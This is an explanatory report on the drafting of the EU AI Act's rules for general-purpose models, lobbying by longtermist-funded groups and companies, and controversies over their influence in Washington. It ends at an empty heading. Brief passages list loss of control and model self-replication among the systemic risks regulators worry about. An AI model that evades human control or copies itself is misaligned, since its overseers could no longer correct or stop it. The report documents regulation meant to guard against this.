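The provisions on general-purpose systems had not changed since the Czech presidency's proposal of late September, according to Open Future's *The Council adopts common position on the AI Act*, so ChatGPT's release on 30 November cannot explain the decision to include them. Someone had already persuaded governments to cover these systems when few people outside the field had heard of them.

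In a November profile, which NEWS.am summarizes, Politico gave the Future of Life Institute some of the credit, reporting that it had influenced some of the Act's most disputed parts and won arguments against Google and Microsoft. Kai Zenner, an adviser to the German conservative MEP Axel Voss, called the institute's staff pragmatic and praised their legal and technical expertise. Zenner was in a good position to know because, according to the institute's March paper, Voss had already suggested a version of its recommendation in a draft opinion. It is unclear from the paper whether Voss or the institute had the idea first.

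### Parliament after ChatGPT

Parliament's parties had filed thousands of amendments in 2022. The Greens and the Left wanted to treat a system as high-risk whenever its uses were "undetermined or indeterminate", the ICCL's unusual wording. The liberal Renew group wanted the original developer to meet only the requirements for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The right-wing European Conservatives and Reformists copied the Slovenian exemption.

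As late as February 2023, Schyns thought Parliament might leave the question for later, as the Council had. ChatGPT made postponing it much harder. In March, Benifei and his fellow lead negotiator, Dragoș Tudorache, proposed classifying as high-risk systems that write complex text without human oversight. Voss objected that this would cover many harmless activities. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* counted 67 meetings about AI between lobbyists and MEPs in March, the most of any month that year. OpenAI had four of them.

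Critics of the industry pressed for the Act to cover general-purpose AI (GPAI). The AI Now Institute's *GPAI is high risk, should not be excluded from EU AI Act* presented a brief by Timnit Gebru, Amba Kak and other experts, with more than 50 supporters. Gebru is a prominent critic of longtermism, so support for these rules was not limited to people who shared the donors' longtermist outlook.

Parliament adopted its position in June 2023. A new Article 28b covered "foundation models", a Stanford term for models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks. Developers would have to address foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. Developers of generative models would also have to tell people that the content was machine-made and publish a summary of the copyrighted material used in training. But foundation models would not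 automatically be classed as high-risk, and European Digital Rights complained that the text covered much less than earlier drafts.

In *FLI Position Paper*, Brakel and Uuk (2023) welcomed Article 28b but wanted it to cover all general-purpose systems. They feared that a developer could escape a separate "foundation model" category by refusing to let other companies build on its model. They repeated the demand for outside assessment and asked for a new EU agency. They also wanted developers to run "know your customer" checks, as banks do, to find out whether clients were using the model as agreed. They now mentioned chemical, biological and cyber weapons as well as bias and propaganda. The paper's main recommendations did not include a compute threshold.

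### Tiers and a revolt by three governments

At a trilogue in early October 2023, the Commission suggested treating the most powerful models differently from the rest. Open Future, a think tank that defends open-source software, says in *AI Act and Open Source* that this "two-tier compromise solution" was similar to what it had proposed in July.

Within two weeks the negotiators were discussing a top tier of "very capable foundation models", with abilities that people might not yet fully understand. Their developers would face regular checks by independent auditors and need a strong plan for reducing risk. The Future Society estimated that about ten companies would fall into this tier. It also accused developers of "corporate irresponsibility" for warning regulators of great dangers while racing to build more dangerous models. Microsoft now argued that the Act should cover only the most capable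 models, while Google wanted the negotiators to reject the top tier.

Neither the October 2022 letter nor *Byte by byte* names The Future Society's donors or links its report to a clause in the Act. The estimate may have reassured negotiators that the top tier would burden few companies, but it is weak evidence of longtermist influence.

In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for foundation models, and Parliament's negotiators walked out of a meeting. Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023) warned that this "U-turn" could prevent the whole Act from passing, since European elections were due the following summer.

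The three governments had industries to protect. The French start-up Mistral had raised €105 million four weeks after its founding. Cédric O, a former digital minister and one of Mistral's founding advisers, wrote that Parliament's rules would effectively prohibit European language models, and he helped organize a letter of protest from 150 companies. According to *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024), President Macron openly lobbied for exemptions for open-source developers such as Mistral. In Germany, the founder of Aleph Alpha, which also builds language models, met the whole cabinet at its August retreat, according to Corporate Europe Observatory (2024). After the three governments met with industry in October, the German economy minister, Robert Habeck, called for "innovation-friendly regulation".

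The Commission then offered a compromise that kept the tiers but weakened the duties. Negotiators reached a deal in December, after a session of about 36 hours. Open Future's *Final compromise language on GPAI systems and open source emerges* (2023) reports that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations would automatically count as "systemic" and that most open-source models would not be subject to the obligations.

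France held out a little longer. It thought the threshold was too low and the copyright rules too broad, but it conceded both points, according to Open Future's *Compromise text approved by the Member States* (2024). National ambassadors approved the text unanimously on 2 February 2024, and Parliament passed it on 13 March.

### What Articles 51 to 55 require

The final Act replaces "foundation model" with "general-purpose AI model". Article 53 gives every provider of such a model (usually its developer) four duties:

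- keep technical documentation on training and testing, and show it to regulators on request;
- give companies that build on the model the information they need to understand its abilities and limits;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including requests from rights holders to leave their work out of training;
- publish a summary of the training material.

Open-source providers are exempt from the first two duties unless their model poses systemic risk. Article 54 requires providers based outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it.

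Article 51 sets out which models pose systemic risk. The February 2024 version, *Article 52a* (2024), still had the same number as the old Slovenian exemption. A model falls into the category if it has "high impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Commission can also designate a model with equivalent capabilities or impact, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. An annex lists the criteria it should consider, including the number of parameters and how many businesses use the model. A small model can therefore fall into the category if it is very capable or widely used.

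The Act uses training compute as a first filter, presuming that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations. Llama 3.1 405B exceeds this threshold, and its open release would not exempt it. The Commission can change the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve.

Article 52 allows a provider to challenge the presumption. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will, which may be before training ends. With the notification, it can submit evidence that its model, because of its specific characteristics, exceptionally poses no systemic risk. Suppose a company used 2 × 10^25 operations to train a model that tests showed was much weaker than its rivals. The company could submit the test results, but it would bear the burden of proof, and the model would stay in the category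 if the Commission was not convinced.

Article 55 then adds four more duties. The provider must:

- evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including deliberate attempts to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level;
- track serious incidents and report them, with possible remedies, to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay;
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on against theft and attack.

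A code of practice, written after the Act passed, gives the details.

A provider that has notified the Commission does not need a licence or other permission to finish training or release the model. However, the Commission can later require the provider to restrict or withdraw a dangerous model.

The Act goes further than Biden's order, which required developers to report only the tests they had chosen to run. Article 55 makes the tests compulsory and requires the provider to act on the risks it finds.

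### How much the institute got

| Future of Life Institute's proposal | Final Act | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Developers of general-purpose systems have duties of their own | Article 53 covers all general-purpose models, with some exemptions for open source | Adopted |
| Safety information for companies that build on the system | Documentation on abilities and limits | Adopted |
| High-risk requirements as far as possible | A shorter list of duties | Weakened |
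| Regular checks for new risks and foreseeable misuse | Only for models with systemic risk | Adopted in part |
| Outside assessment before sale | The provider evaluates its own model | Left out |
| "Know your customer" checks | No such duty | Left out |
| A new EU agency | An AI Office inside the Commission | Weakened |

The Future of Life Institute won its first demand, but other groups had made it too. The ICCL had raised the problem before the Council wrote anything about general-purpose systems, and ALLAI supplied much of the argument about small businesses. The institute also had less access to politicians than several of its allies. By mid-January 2023, MEPs had recorded 1,012 meetings about AI. Google had 28 of them and the consumer organization BEUC had 18, while the institute was not in the top ten. These counts are incomplete because most MEPs could choose whether to report their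 meetings. The institute also reached people in other ways, including through a website on the Act that it maintained throughout the negotiations.

The best textual evidence for its influence is in the definition. The October 2022 letter, citing a paper Uuk co-wrote that month, describes systems that can accomplish "a range of distinct tasks". Parliament's June 2023 text has "a wide range of distinctive tasks", and the final Act has "a wide range of distinct tasks". Brakel and Uuk had argued in July that the word "distinct" was crucial. The dates fit, but "distinct" is an ordinary word, so this is much weaker evidence than the match between *Frontier AI Regulation* and Biden's order.

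The case that the institute shaped the tiers, the threshold and the duties in Article 55 is even weaker. The institute opposed splitting general-purpose systems into classes. It wanted risk assessment, but so did Parliament. Its papers don't explain why the EU chose a threshold ten times lower than Biden's.

The copyright duties came from Parliament's text, over the objections of Google, Microsoft and Meta, and were unrelated to the institute's draft articles. They mainly benefit publishers, artists and other rights holders.

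ChatGPT's release probably did more than any lobbying to make the rules binding. In December 2022 governments were content to leave the details for later, but six months after the release Parliament had written them into its text. The institute's earlier work may have mattered because it gave negotiators a definition, arguments and draft clauses before the public became interested.

Companies had more effect on how far the rules went. *The Dynamics of Regulatory Decision-Making for General Purpose AI* (Wang, 2025), an undergraduate thesis at Peking University, uses process tracing, which reconstructs a decision step by step and checks each possible cause against the record. Wang concludes that EU legislators resisted pressure from large American companies until June 2023, then gave way to smaller European ones such as Mistral and Aleph Alpha. These firms could reach ministers through their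 own governments, seemed more credible, and appealed to the wish for a European AI industry.

Corporate Europe Observatory thinks the American companies had succeeded earlier, by June, when Parliament dropped the idea of making all general-purpose systems high-risk. The group campaigns against corporate lobbying, so it is inclined to find such successes, but Parliament did change its text. The two accounts can both be partly right, since Parliament's retreat in the spring was followed by a larger one in the autumn.

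Wang asks why the rules became weaker but leaves open why there were any rules in the first place. The funded groups would matter most in answering that second question.

### From the supply chain to systemic risk

In 2022 supporters of the rules talked mostly about fairness between large developers and small customers. This argument suited the Act, which is largely a product safety law, and let the institute work with groups that had little interest in extinction risk. The institute also played on European fears of American and Chinese dominance, according to NEWS.am. Brakel and Uuk had stated the institute's purpose in public, but an MEP who read only the position papers could easily have missed it.

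Article 53 still reflects that argument. The Act regulates the most powerful models for a different reason, "systemic risk", which it defines as a risk specific to the most advanced models that has a significant impact on the EU market, because of their reach or because of harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Brakel and Uuk had written of "systemic risks to society" in July 2023, but the EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 already used the term "systemic risk", so the negotiators did not need the institute to suggest it.

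The preamble to the AI Act gives examples of dangers, including chemical and biological weapons, hacking, bias and disinformation. It also includes loss of control over models that do not follow human intentions, and models that copy themselves or train other models. People who fear human extinction talk about these most, though the Act does not mention extinction.

According to the preamble, the list draws on "international approaches", and much of it matches the G7's October 2023 code of conduct for AI developers almost word for word. Several items, including self-replication, had also appeared in the promises that companies made to the White House that July. The Alignment Research Center's earlier tests of GPT-4 may have helped put self-replication on the list, but only indirectly, through the companies, the White House and the G7.

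## The dispute over the funders' influence, 2023 and 2024

The Future of Life Institute campaigned in Brussels under its own name, but much of the funders' money in Washington went to researchers and congressional staff who did not present themselves as representing anyone. Politico's Brendan Bordelon described this network in October 2023 in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. Over the next year, critics argued that donors should not pay for congressional staff, that the rules the donors favoured would protect large AI companies, that talk of extinction drew attention away from present harms, and that the experts all came from one closed community.

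### Privately paid staff in Congress

Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, thought congressional fellows should not work on issues where the organization paying them has specific policy interests. He also said they should not draft laws or brief lawmakers on subjects where their backers could gain. He believed the Horizon fellowship let the AI industry insert its own people into Congress.

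David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, was more concerned about disclosure. He thought paying fellows through Horizon looked like an attempt to mask their ties to Open Philanthropy or the AI companies. He compared it to a pro-Israel lobby using a supposedly independent foundation to put foreign policy experts in congressional offices.

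Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, replied that the organization had played no active part in choosing, training or placing fellows, even while it housed the program. He called it "misguided" to think that Open Philanthropy, its funders or its grantees were motivated by money. Horizon's Remco Zwetsloot said that ideally Congress would have permanent experts of its own, partly so that corporate lobbyists could not overpower it. He hoped fellowships like his would one day be unnecessary.

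Much of the information was already public, since Horizon named its fellows on its website. Zwetsloot had not disclosed how much of Horizon's money still came from Open Philanthropy. Tax filings compiled by Grantable show that Good Ventures, the foundation behind Open Philanthropy, gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023, about 99 percent of the gifts listed. Horizon may still have made its own decisions, but Skaggs had good reason to ask for fuller disclosure.

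The evidence that the donors wanted to profit is much weaker. A rule that helped Anthropic could have made Dustin Moskovitz richer, but he had pledged any returns to philanthropy. The Washington Examiner reported that in 2025 he transferred his stake, by then worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest.

Stretton's rule about policy interests would apply even if nobody stood to profit, and Open Philanthropy clearly had such interests. Applied strictly, the rule would also restrict many other fellowships, because donors tend to pay for experts on subjects they care about. It would also have applied earlier, when the philanthropy of Eric Schmidt, a former Google chief executive with large investments in AI, indirectly paid staff in the White House science office, as *Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022) describes. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer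 scientist who co-wrote the 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, thought Open Philanthropy was following "the same playbook".

### Whom licensing would protect

Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, argued that only some companies could cope with a licensing system, so licences would entrench the leading companies. The economist Robin Hanson, a former effective altruist, suggested in *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, another Politico article, that effective altruists might accept that result because many of them think a few closely watched companies are safer than a large number of competitors. This motive is more plausible than profit because it follows from their stated fears.

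Levine answered that rules for frontier models would impose costs "specifically for companies that already have vast resources", and would give an advantage to start-ups and independent researchers, who would be exempt because they build less dangerous systems.

No government had licensed frontier models, so there were no compliance costs to measure. As an illustration, assume that a licence for a $70 million training run, Heim and Koessler's figure for 10^26 operations, costs $5 million in tests and paperwork. Levine is right about the small start-up, which would pay nothing because it trains a much smaller model. Raji is right about the challenger attempting its first $70 million run. A giant such as Microsoft could easily absorb the expense, but the challenger would pay 7 percent more and have to wait for approval while its established rivals were already selling products.

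The result also depends on the threshold above which a licence is required. Levine described rules that exempt small developers, but the hardware licence in the RAND plan would have affected companies well behind the leaders.

The companies were divided. OpenAI's Sam Altman asked Congress for licensing, as one would expect from Raji's argument, while Anthropic's Jack Clark opposed it. In 2024 IBM and Meta led a loose campaign against strict safety rules, joined by the chipmaker Nvidia, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the libertarian billionaire Charles Koch and some smaller start-ups, according to *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand*.

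IBM and Meta fought strict rules, which they would have had little reason to do if those rules protected every large company. Meta lets anyone download its models, and requiring a licence to release a model would threaten that practice more than it would threaten OpenAI, which runs its leading models on computers it controls. Licensing would probably have favoured companies with OpenAI's business model over both open developers and new challengers.

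### Extinction and present harms

In June 2023 the editors of Nature told people in an editorial to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, an essay written in reply, quotes their conclusion that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". Venkatasubramanian said that members of Congress have little patience for technology and may take only "one shot" at AI before they lose interest. A law about hypothetical superintelligence could then use up the only chance to pass one about biased hiring software.

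RAND's spokesman, Jeffrey Hiday, replied that analysts can and should discuss catastrophic risks alongside other effects of AI. Alexander Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, said the organization's focus on catastrophes did not mean it dismissed other research. He pointed out that people had called its work on pandemics speculative before COVID-19, and that data on catastrophes that have not happened will always be limited.

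*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested whether such narratives distract the public. The experiments ran between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, recruited through the survey platform Prolific and balanced for ideology and gender. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans. Hoes and Gilardi registered their hypotheses in advance.

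Hoes and Gilardi randomly divided the participants into four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short introductions on a single topic: AI as a threat to humanity's survival, immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits. The fourth group read nothing. ChatGPT rewrote real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in topic but not in writing quality. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely each was within ten years, and how much it would matter.

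The headlines about extinction did affect people's views of extinction. On a five-point scale, they raised the rating of AI's capability to cause such a disaster by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Their effects on ratings of *immediate* harms, compared with reading nothing, were smaller or inconsistent:

| Rating of immediate harms | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
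|---|---|---|
| Capability (1 to 5) | +0.18 (p < 0.01) | +0.12 (p = 0.22) |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | +0.36 (p = 0.37) | +0.07 (p = 0.71) |
| Impact (1 to 10) | −0.42 (p = 0.051) | +0.11 (p = 0.67) |

The p-values are adjusted for the large number of hypotheses. A low value means that chance alone would rarely produce so large a difference.

The fall of 0.42 in the second experiment is the best evidence for distraction. Its p-value was just above the usual cutoff of 0.05, and the larger third experiment did not replicate it. The 95 percent confidence interval for the third experiment, calculated from its unadjusted p-value (0.45), runs from about −0.2 to +0.4, which is evidence against a fall as large as 0.42. In every group, participants thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

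This is good evidence that reading a few stories about extinction does not make people care much less about bias or lost jobs. The experiments did not test months of repeated coverage, and they let participants rate both kinds of danger as serious without choosing between them. A Senate committee does have to choose, because an afternoon spent on biological weapons cannot also be spent on facial recognition, even if every senator cares about both.

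The evidence about lawmakers is thinner. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, said in late 2023 that very few of the tech-funded groups asked him to regulate biased facial recognition. His remark shows what those groups wanted from him, but other people could still raise bias with him. In September 2023, groups including Public Citizen and the American Civil Liberties Union held a briefing in the Capitol on civil rights and AI, and Senator Cory Booker attended.

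Most of Biden's executive order dealt with matters other than frontier models, and members of both parties introduced bills on deepfakes, privacy and workers' rights in 2023. Congress passed neither a licensing law nor a broad law against AI discrimination in 2023 or 2024. This record is not evidence that fear of extinction crowded out everything else, though no one can tell how lawmakers would otherwise have used the time.

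### A closed community of experts

In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024) examine how the people who worry about AI catastrophe became a field. They look at its web forums and career advice, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. They conclude that overlapping groups interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk have merged into one "epistemic community", with shared values and ways of deciding what counts as knowledge.

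They illustrate this with an imaginary computer science student who joins a reading group on Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, follows discussions on the movement's forums, and chooses a career working on AI risk. The student takes a job building language models and reads safety papers on the same forums. By then, one community has shaped the student's ethics, career and technical reading.

Ahmed and colleagues argue that the community will keep its influence over public debate because its members work in companies, universities and policy organizations. An official who consults one expert from each may therefore get advice that is less independent than it appears, as the overlap between the RAND plan and Muehlhauser's list suggests.

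The study describes one community in depth and deliberately leaves out parallel ones, including the researchers and activists who work on AI's present harms, so it cannot show that AI safety is more closed than other fields. A shared outlook also does not make a community's forecasts false, any more than shared training, journals and assumptions make epidemiologists' forecasts false.

Outside checks on a field's results are a better test of whether it is too closed. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, coded a pilot sample of ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent replication, outside audit or external attempt to break its central claim. Because the sample is so small, the true share of papers citing such a check could be as high as 28 percent. Nine of the ten did discuss their limitations or remaining risks. Navaie was the only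 coder, and the pilot does not show that other AI research does better because it had no comparison group. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that by working outside universities, AI safety researchers escaped some of academia's problems but may also have lost some of its strengths.

Money may have discouraged criticism as well. Nancy Connell, a biosecurity researcher, said her superiors at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security repeatedly pressed staff to focus on "global catastrophic biological risks" to win grants from Open Philanthropy. The center replied that its work on large-scale threats long predated its first grant in 2016, and that Open Philanthropy had not funded it to study existential risks. This reply doesn't fully address her complaint, which was about how staff had to present their work.

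Two other biosecurity researchers would criticize the funders only anonymously, because groups linked to effective altruism funded their organizations. Even if they had no reason to fear retaliation, their reluctance to criticize openly would make the experts look more united than they were. Berger acknowledged "genuine and important expert disagreement" and said Open Philanthropy did not want to hide it.

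### The House committee's letter

On 14 December 2023, six leaders of the House Science Committee and its subcommittees, three from each party, wrote to the director of NIST about the new US AI Safety Institute. Frank Lucas, the committee's Republican chairman, and Zoe Lofgren, its senior Democrat, led the group (Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee, *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence*, 2023).

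The lawmakers were worried about how NIST would choose the institute's research partners. According to Lucas's spokeswoman, NIST officials told committee staff on 2 November that they planned to fund two outside groups without any apparent competition or public notice. The officials did not mention the plan at a public session two weeks later or at another staff briefing in December. In their letter, the lawmakers also complained that outside groups doing AI safety research often "hide behind secrecy" and "fail to provide evidence of their claims".

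The lawmakers did not name the two groups. *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank* reports that two anonymous sources told Politico that RAND was one of them, but Lucas's spokeswoman would neither confirm nor deny it. NIST said it was considering a competitive process and had made no decision.

A footnote in the letter cited a RAND report on AI and biological weapons as an example of research without academic peer review. In a later version of the article, *Congress Warns Science Agency Over AI Grant To Techlinked Think Tank* (2023), a RAND spokeswoman said that the committee had misrepresented the report and that it had gone through RAND's usual quality checks, including peer review. The two sides may have meant different things by peer review, since an institute can have experts review its reports without sending them to an academic journal.

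Raji had a more basic objection to research of this kind. She said the supposedly dangerous information in one study, by researchers Open Philanthropy had funded, was available to anyone through Google. Answering that objection would require a study comparing people using a model with people using only a search engine.

The letter is the most substantial official criticism. Its signatories came from both parties and objected to something NIST had told their staff. Their grounds for objecting did not depend on either group's connection to Open Philanthropy.

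### Ted Cruz's inquiries

Senator Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, first focused on the government's privately paid staff. In July 2024 he wrote about them to the Federal Trade Commission, the Commerce and Transportation departments, and the National Science Foundation. His letter to the Federal Trade Commission (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024) cites Bordelon's October article.

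The Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries of Biden Admin* explains Cruz's reasoning. The White House had announced that agencies had completed every action Biden's order required by then, yet they had hired only 150 people for AI jobs. Cruz suspected that the agencies had filled the gap with temporary staff under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act. Axios reports that he asked them for information about any such employees.

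He also wrote that these fellows might be "shaping federal policy to benefit their organizations' funders". The hiring figures are weak evidence for that, because permanent staff could have done much of the work. Ben Buchanan, who had joined the Biden White House from CSET under the same Act, later told the Washington Examiner that both Biden and Trump had used it to hire AI experts.

In his letter of 13 September, published by the Senate Commerce Committee, Cruz gave RAND two weeks to explain its part in drafting the order and to name the staff involved. The Benton Institute's *Sen Cruz Sounds Alarm Over Industry Role* (2024) lists five requests in all, including one for a list of meetings. RAND does not appear to have published a reply.

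Cruz also accused RAND of helping the Biden administration censor Americans online. He pointed to two Homeland Security contracts for research on misinformation, and to a RAND paper suggesting that the government set basic requirements for content moderation. The paper gives him some grounds for concern about RAND's views on speech, but a contract to research misinformation does not require anyone to delete posts. The executive order's reporting rules for large models also did not concern political opinions.

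His letter is more useful on personal connections. It notes that Matheny sat on the board of Horizon, which placed fellows at RAND.

FedScoop reports that in November Cruz asked the Justice Department whether GovAI, which is based in Britain, had registered under the Foreign Agents Registration Act. The act requires some foreign organizations to disclose political work in the United States. Cruz's request was not a finding that GovAI had broken the law.

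### What reporters documented

Bordelon's articles set off much of this dispute, and they contain both solid reporting and claims that are much harder to prove:

| Documented | Inferred or unconfirmed |
|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy's money paid fellows in offices working on AI bills | The fellows turned those bills towards extinction risk |
| RAND staff gave the White House recommendations for the order | Open Philanthropy's grants determined what RAND recommended |
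| NIST told House staff it planned two awards without a competition | RAND was to receive one of them |
| Moskovitz invested in Anthropic | The donors wanted rules that would protect that investment |

Bordelon also obtained a recording of a RAND meeting at which employees worried about effective altruism's influence on their work. Their concern is better evidence than an outsider's suspicion because they knew RAND from the inside, but it doesn't show that a funder gave instructions. In *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy*, Schreckinger (2023) asked Bordelon what was wrong with the funding if donors did not dictate conclusions. Bordelon answered that the grants often came with few conditions beyond a subject to focus on, but that when many think tanks accept the same subject, they create an "echo chamber".

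In the same interview, Bordelon said that even critics think most of these people sincerely fear AI. He then offered a "deliberate distraction" as an easy explanation for all the money. Both could be true of different people, since a donor might sincerely fear AI while a company that benefits from the donor's campaign wants a distraction, but his reporting did not identify anyone who had planned one.

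Other journalists sometimes claimed more than the evidence supported. In the Fortune article *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, Lazzaro (2023) wrote that Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence", though Bordelon had found many of the placements and grants on public websites.

### The funded groups and the industry's lobbyists

According to Lazzaro, Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022, or about $17 million a quarter. Bordelon's *AI doomsayers funded by billionaires ramp up lobbying* reports that the Center for AI Safety and the Center for AI Policy, a separate advocacy group, each spent close to $100,000 in the last quarter of 2023. The five companies' quarterly average was more than eighty times the two groups' combined spending, but it covers lobbying on all issues, including taxes and competition.

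Public Citizen, a consumer group critical of corporate power, counted 3,400 corporate AI lobbyists, according to Common Dreams' *What's Scarier Than Unchecked AI?*. *AI Lobby Expands* reports that the number of organizations lobbying on AI rose by more than 20 percent in the first half of 2024, based on data from OpenSecrets, which tracks political money. A summary of OpenSecrets' 2023 data posted by Espiritdescali lists groups other than companies among the first-time AI lobbyists, including the trade union federation AFL-CIO and the civil rights group NAACP.

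Lobbying totals exclude most of what Open Philanthropy funded. Its main AI policy grants in Washington came to about $152 million from 2019 to 2024, or roughly $25 million a year, more than a third of what the five companies spent on lobbying in 2022. But most of the grant money paid for research and training at places like CSET, and the companies' lobbying figures exclude any research they fund.

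This helps explain why each side could call itself outspent. Hanson described the money for AI fellows and staff as "overwhelmingly lopsided" in favour of effective altruists. The Center for AI Policy's *AI's Lobbying Surge and Public Safety* says safety advocates have far less lobbying money than the companies. Groups concerned with present harms had far fewer fellows in Congress, but in November 2023 ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for work on such harms.

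Both the funded groups and the industry had good access to lawmakers. At least two Horizon fellows appear in photographs of the Senate's closed AI forum in September 2023, which the heads of the largest technology companies attended. Craig Albright, the chief lobbyist for a software trade group, said in ABC News' *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress* that on AI his side was "pushing on an open door". Varun Krovi, a lobbyist for the Center for AI Safety's advocacy arm, favoured educating lawmakers because it builds trust without asking them to support or oppose a bill.

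By 2024 the industry was winning more of the arguments. It had spent tens of millions of dollars on a campaign to block strict safety rules and turn lawmakers' attention to China, according to Politico reporting cited in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #35*. Nvidia, which had hired its first lobbyist only in late 2022, was attacking a proposal from CNAS, an Open Philanthropy grantee.

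Lieu said in 2023 that frontier models "freaked" him out, and he called for regulation. In 2024, as co-chair of the House's AI task force, he told Politico he would need to know the specific threat before he could write a law. The industry may not have been the only cause of that change. In November 2023, after a Future of Life Institute researcher pressed him to restrict openly released models, Lieu already said he wasn't sure the danger was as great as such groups believed.

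## The EU code of practice and the start of enforcement, 2024 to 2026

In a few lines, Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to test them, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. It does not specify how good a test has to be, when a risk is too high, or how many days "without undue delay" allows. The Act left these details to a voluntary code of practice. Most of the funded groups' 2023 proposals on testing and reporting were about details like these, so the code gave the groups another chance to get their ideas into European rules.

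A company that signs the code can point to it as evidence that it obeys the Act, while any other company has to prove compliance in its own way. CSET describes this advantage as a "presumption of conformity", but the code states that following it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance.

### Who wrote the code

The AI Office, the Commission's unit for these rules, invited participants in July 2024 and divided them into four working groups. One covered transparency and copyright, and the other three covered assessing risks, reducing them, and managing that work within companies. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), 13 independent experts wrote the code with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, including AI companies, rights holders and civil society groups. The AI Office had chosen these experts as chairs and vice-chairs.

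Drafts of the code appeared in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and the final version on 10 July 2025 (Freshfields, *EU AI Act unpacked #26*, 2025). Comments on each draft were due within weeks. *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2025) set a deadline of 15 January 2025, so participants had to read it over the Christmas holidays.

Nine of the 13 wrote the chapter on safety and security, and several had been involved earlier in the history of these proposals. Markus Anderljung, lead author of *Frontier AI Regulation*, has the clearest link to the funders because he worked at GovAI, which Open Philanthropy funded. Nitarshan Rajkumar had been the British government's only frontier AI researcher in early 2023. Alexander Zacherl had helped build the technical team at the UK AI Safety Institute, according to Sharing4Good's *The kick-off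 Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the group on reducing risks, had signed both the pause letter and the extinction statement. When he started a non-profit laboratory called LawZero in June 2025, its backers included Jaan Tallinn, the Future of Life Institute and Open Philanthropy. But Bengio had also won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, so the Commission had little need for a donor to recommend him. Others who wrote the chapter had different backgrounds. Marietje Schaake, for example, is a former liberal MEP.

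### What a signatory has to do

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) begins with a "Safety and Security Framework", in which each company explains how it decides whether a risk is acceptable, what protections it will add as models become more dangerous, and who is responsible. The company must also estimate when it will have a model in a higher risk tier than any it has built so far.

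The company has to finish the framework at least two weeks before releasing the model, and then has five business days to give the AI Office an unredacted copy. The office could therefore have about a week to read the framework before the release, but it does not have to approve it.

Next, the company identifies the systemic risks. It must always consider four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It must also list other possible risks and decide which are systemic. For each systemic risk, it writes scenarios of how the harm could happen.

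The company then analyses each risk in five ways. For biological weapons, it would gather evidence that does not depend on the model, such as studies of past attacks, and test what the model can do. It would also work out how a would-be attacker might use a chatbot's answers to make a weapon, estimate the risk, and keep watching for signs of misuse after release.

The company compares the results with its risk tiers, allowing a margin for error. If the risk is unacceptable, it must add safeguards and reassess, and it may not go ahead until the risk is acceptable. Each company sets its own tiers, mainly by what a model can do. One might require its strongest safeguards once a model can help a biology student recreate a known virus, while another might wait until the model can help someone with no training. Both would have to justify their choice to the AI Office.

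The code also requires independent outside evaluators to test the model, unless it is as safe as one already assessed or the company has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. In 2022, the Future of Life Institute had asked for outside assessment before sale, but the Act left it out. The code restores part of that proposal, though the evaluators don't issue a certificate and cannot block a release.

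Before putting the model on the market, the company sends the AI Office a model report describing the model, its risks and the safeguards, as ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains. After release, it must report serious incidents that the model has caused or may have caused. The deadlines depend on the harm:

| Harm | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
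| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The company sends updates every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report is due within 60 days of the resolution, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025).

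### The ideas of 2023 in the code

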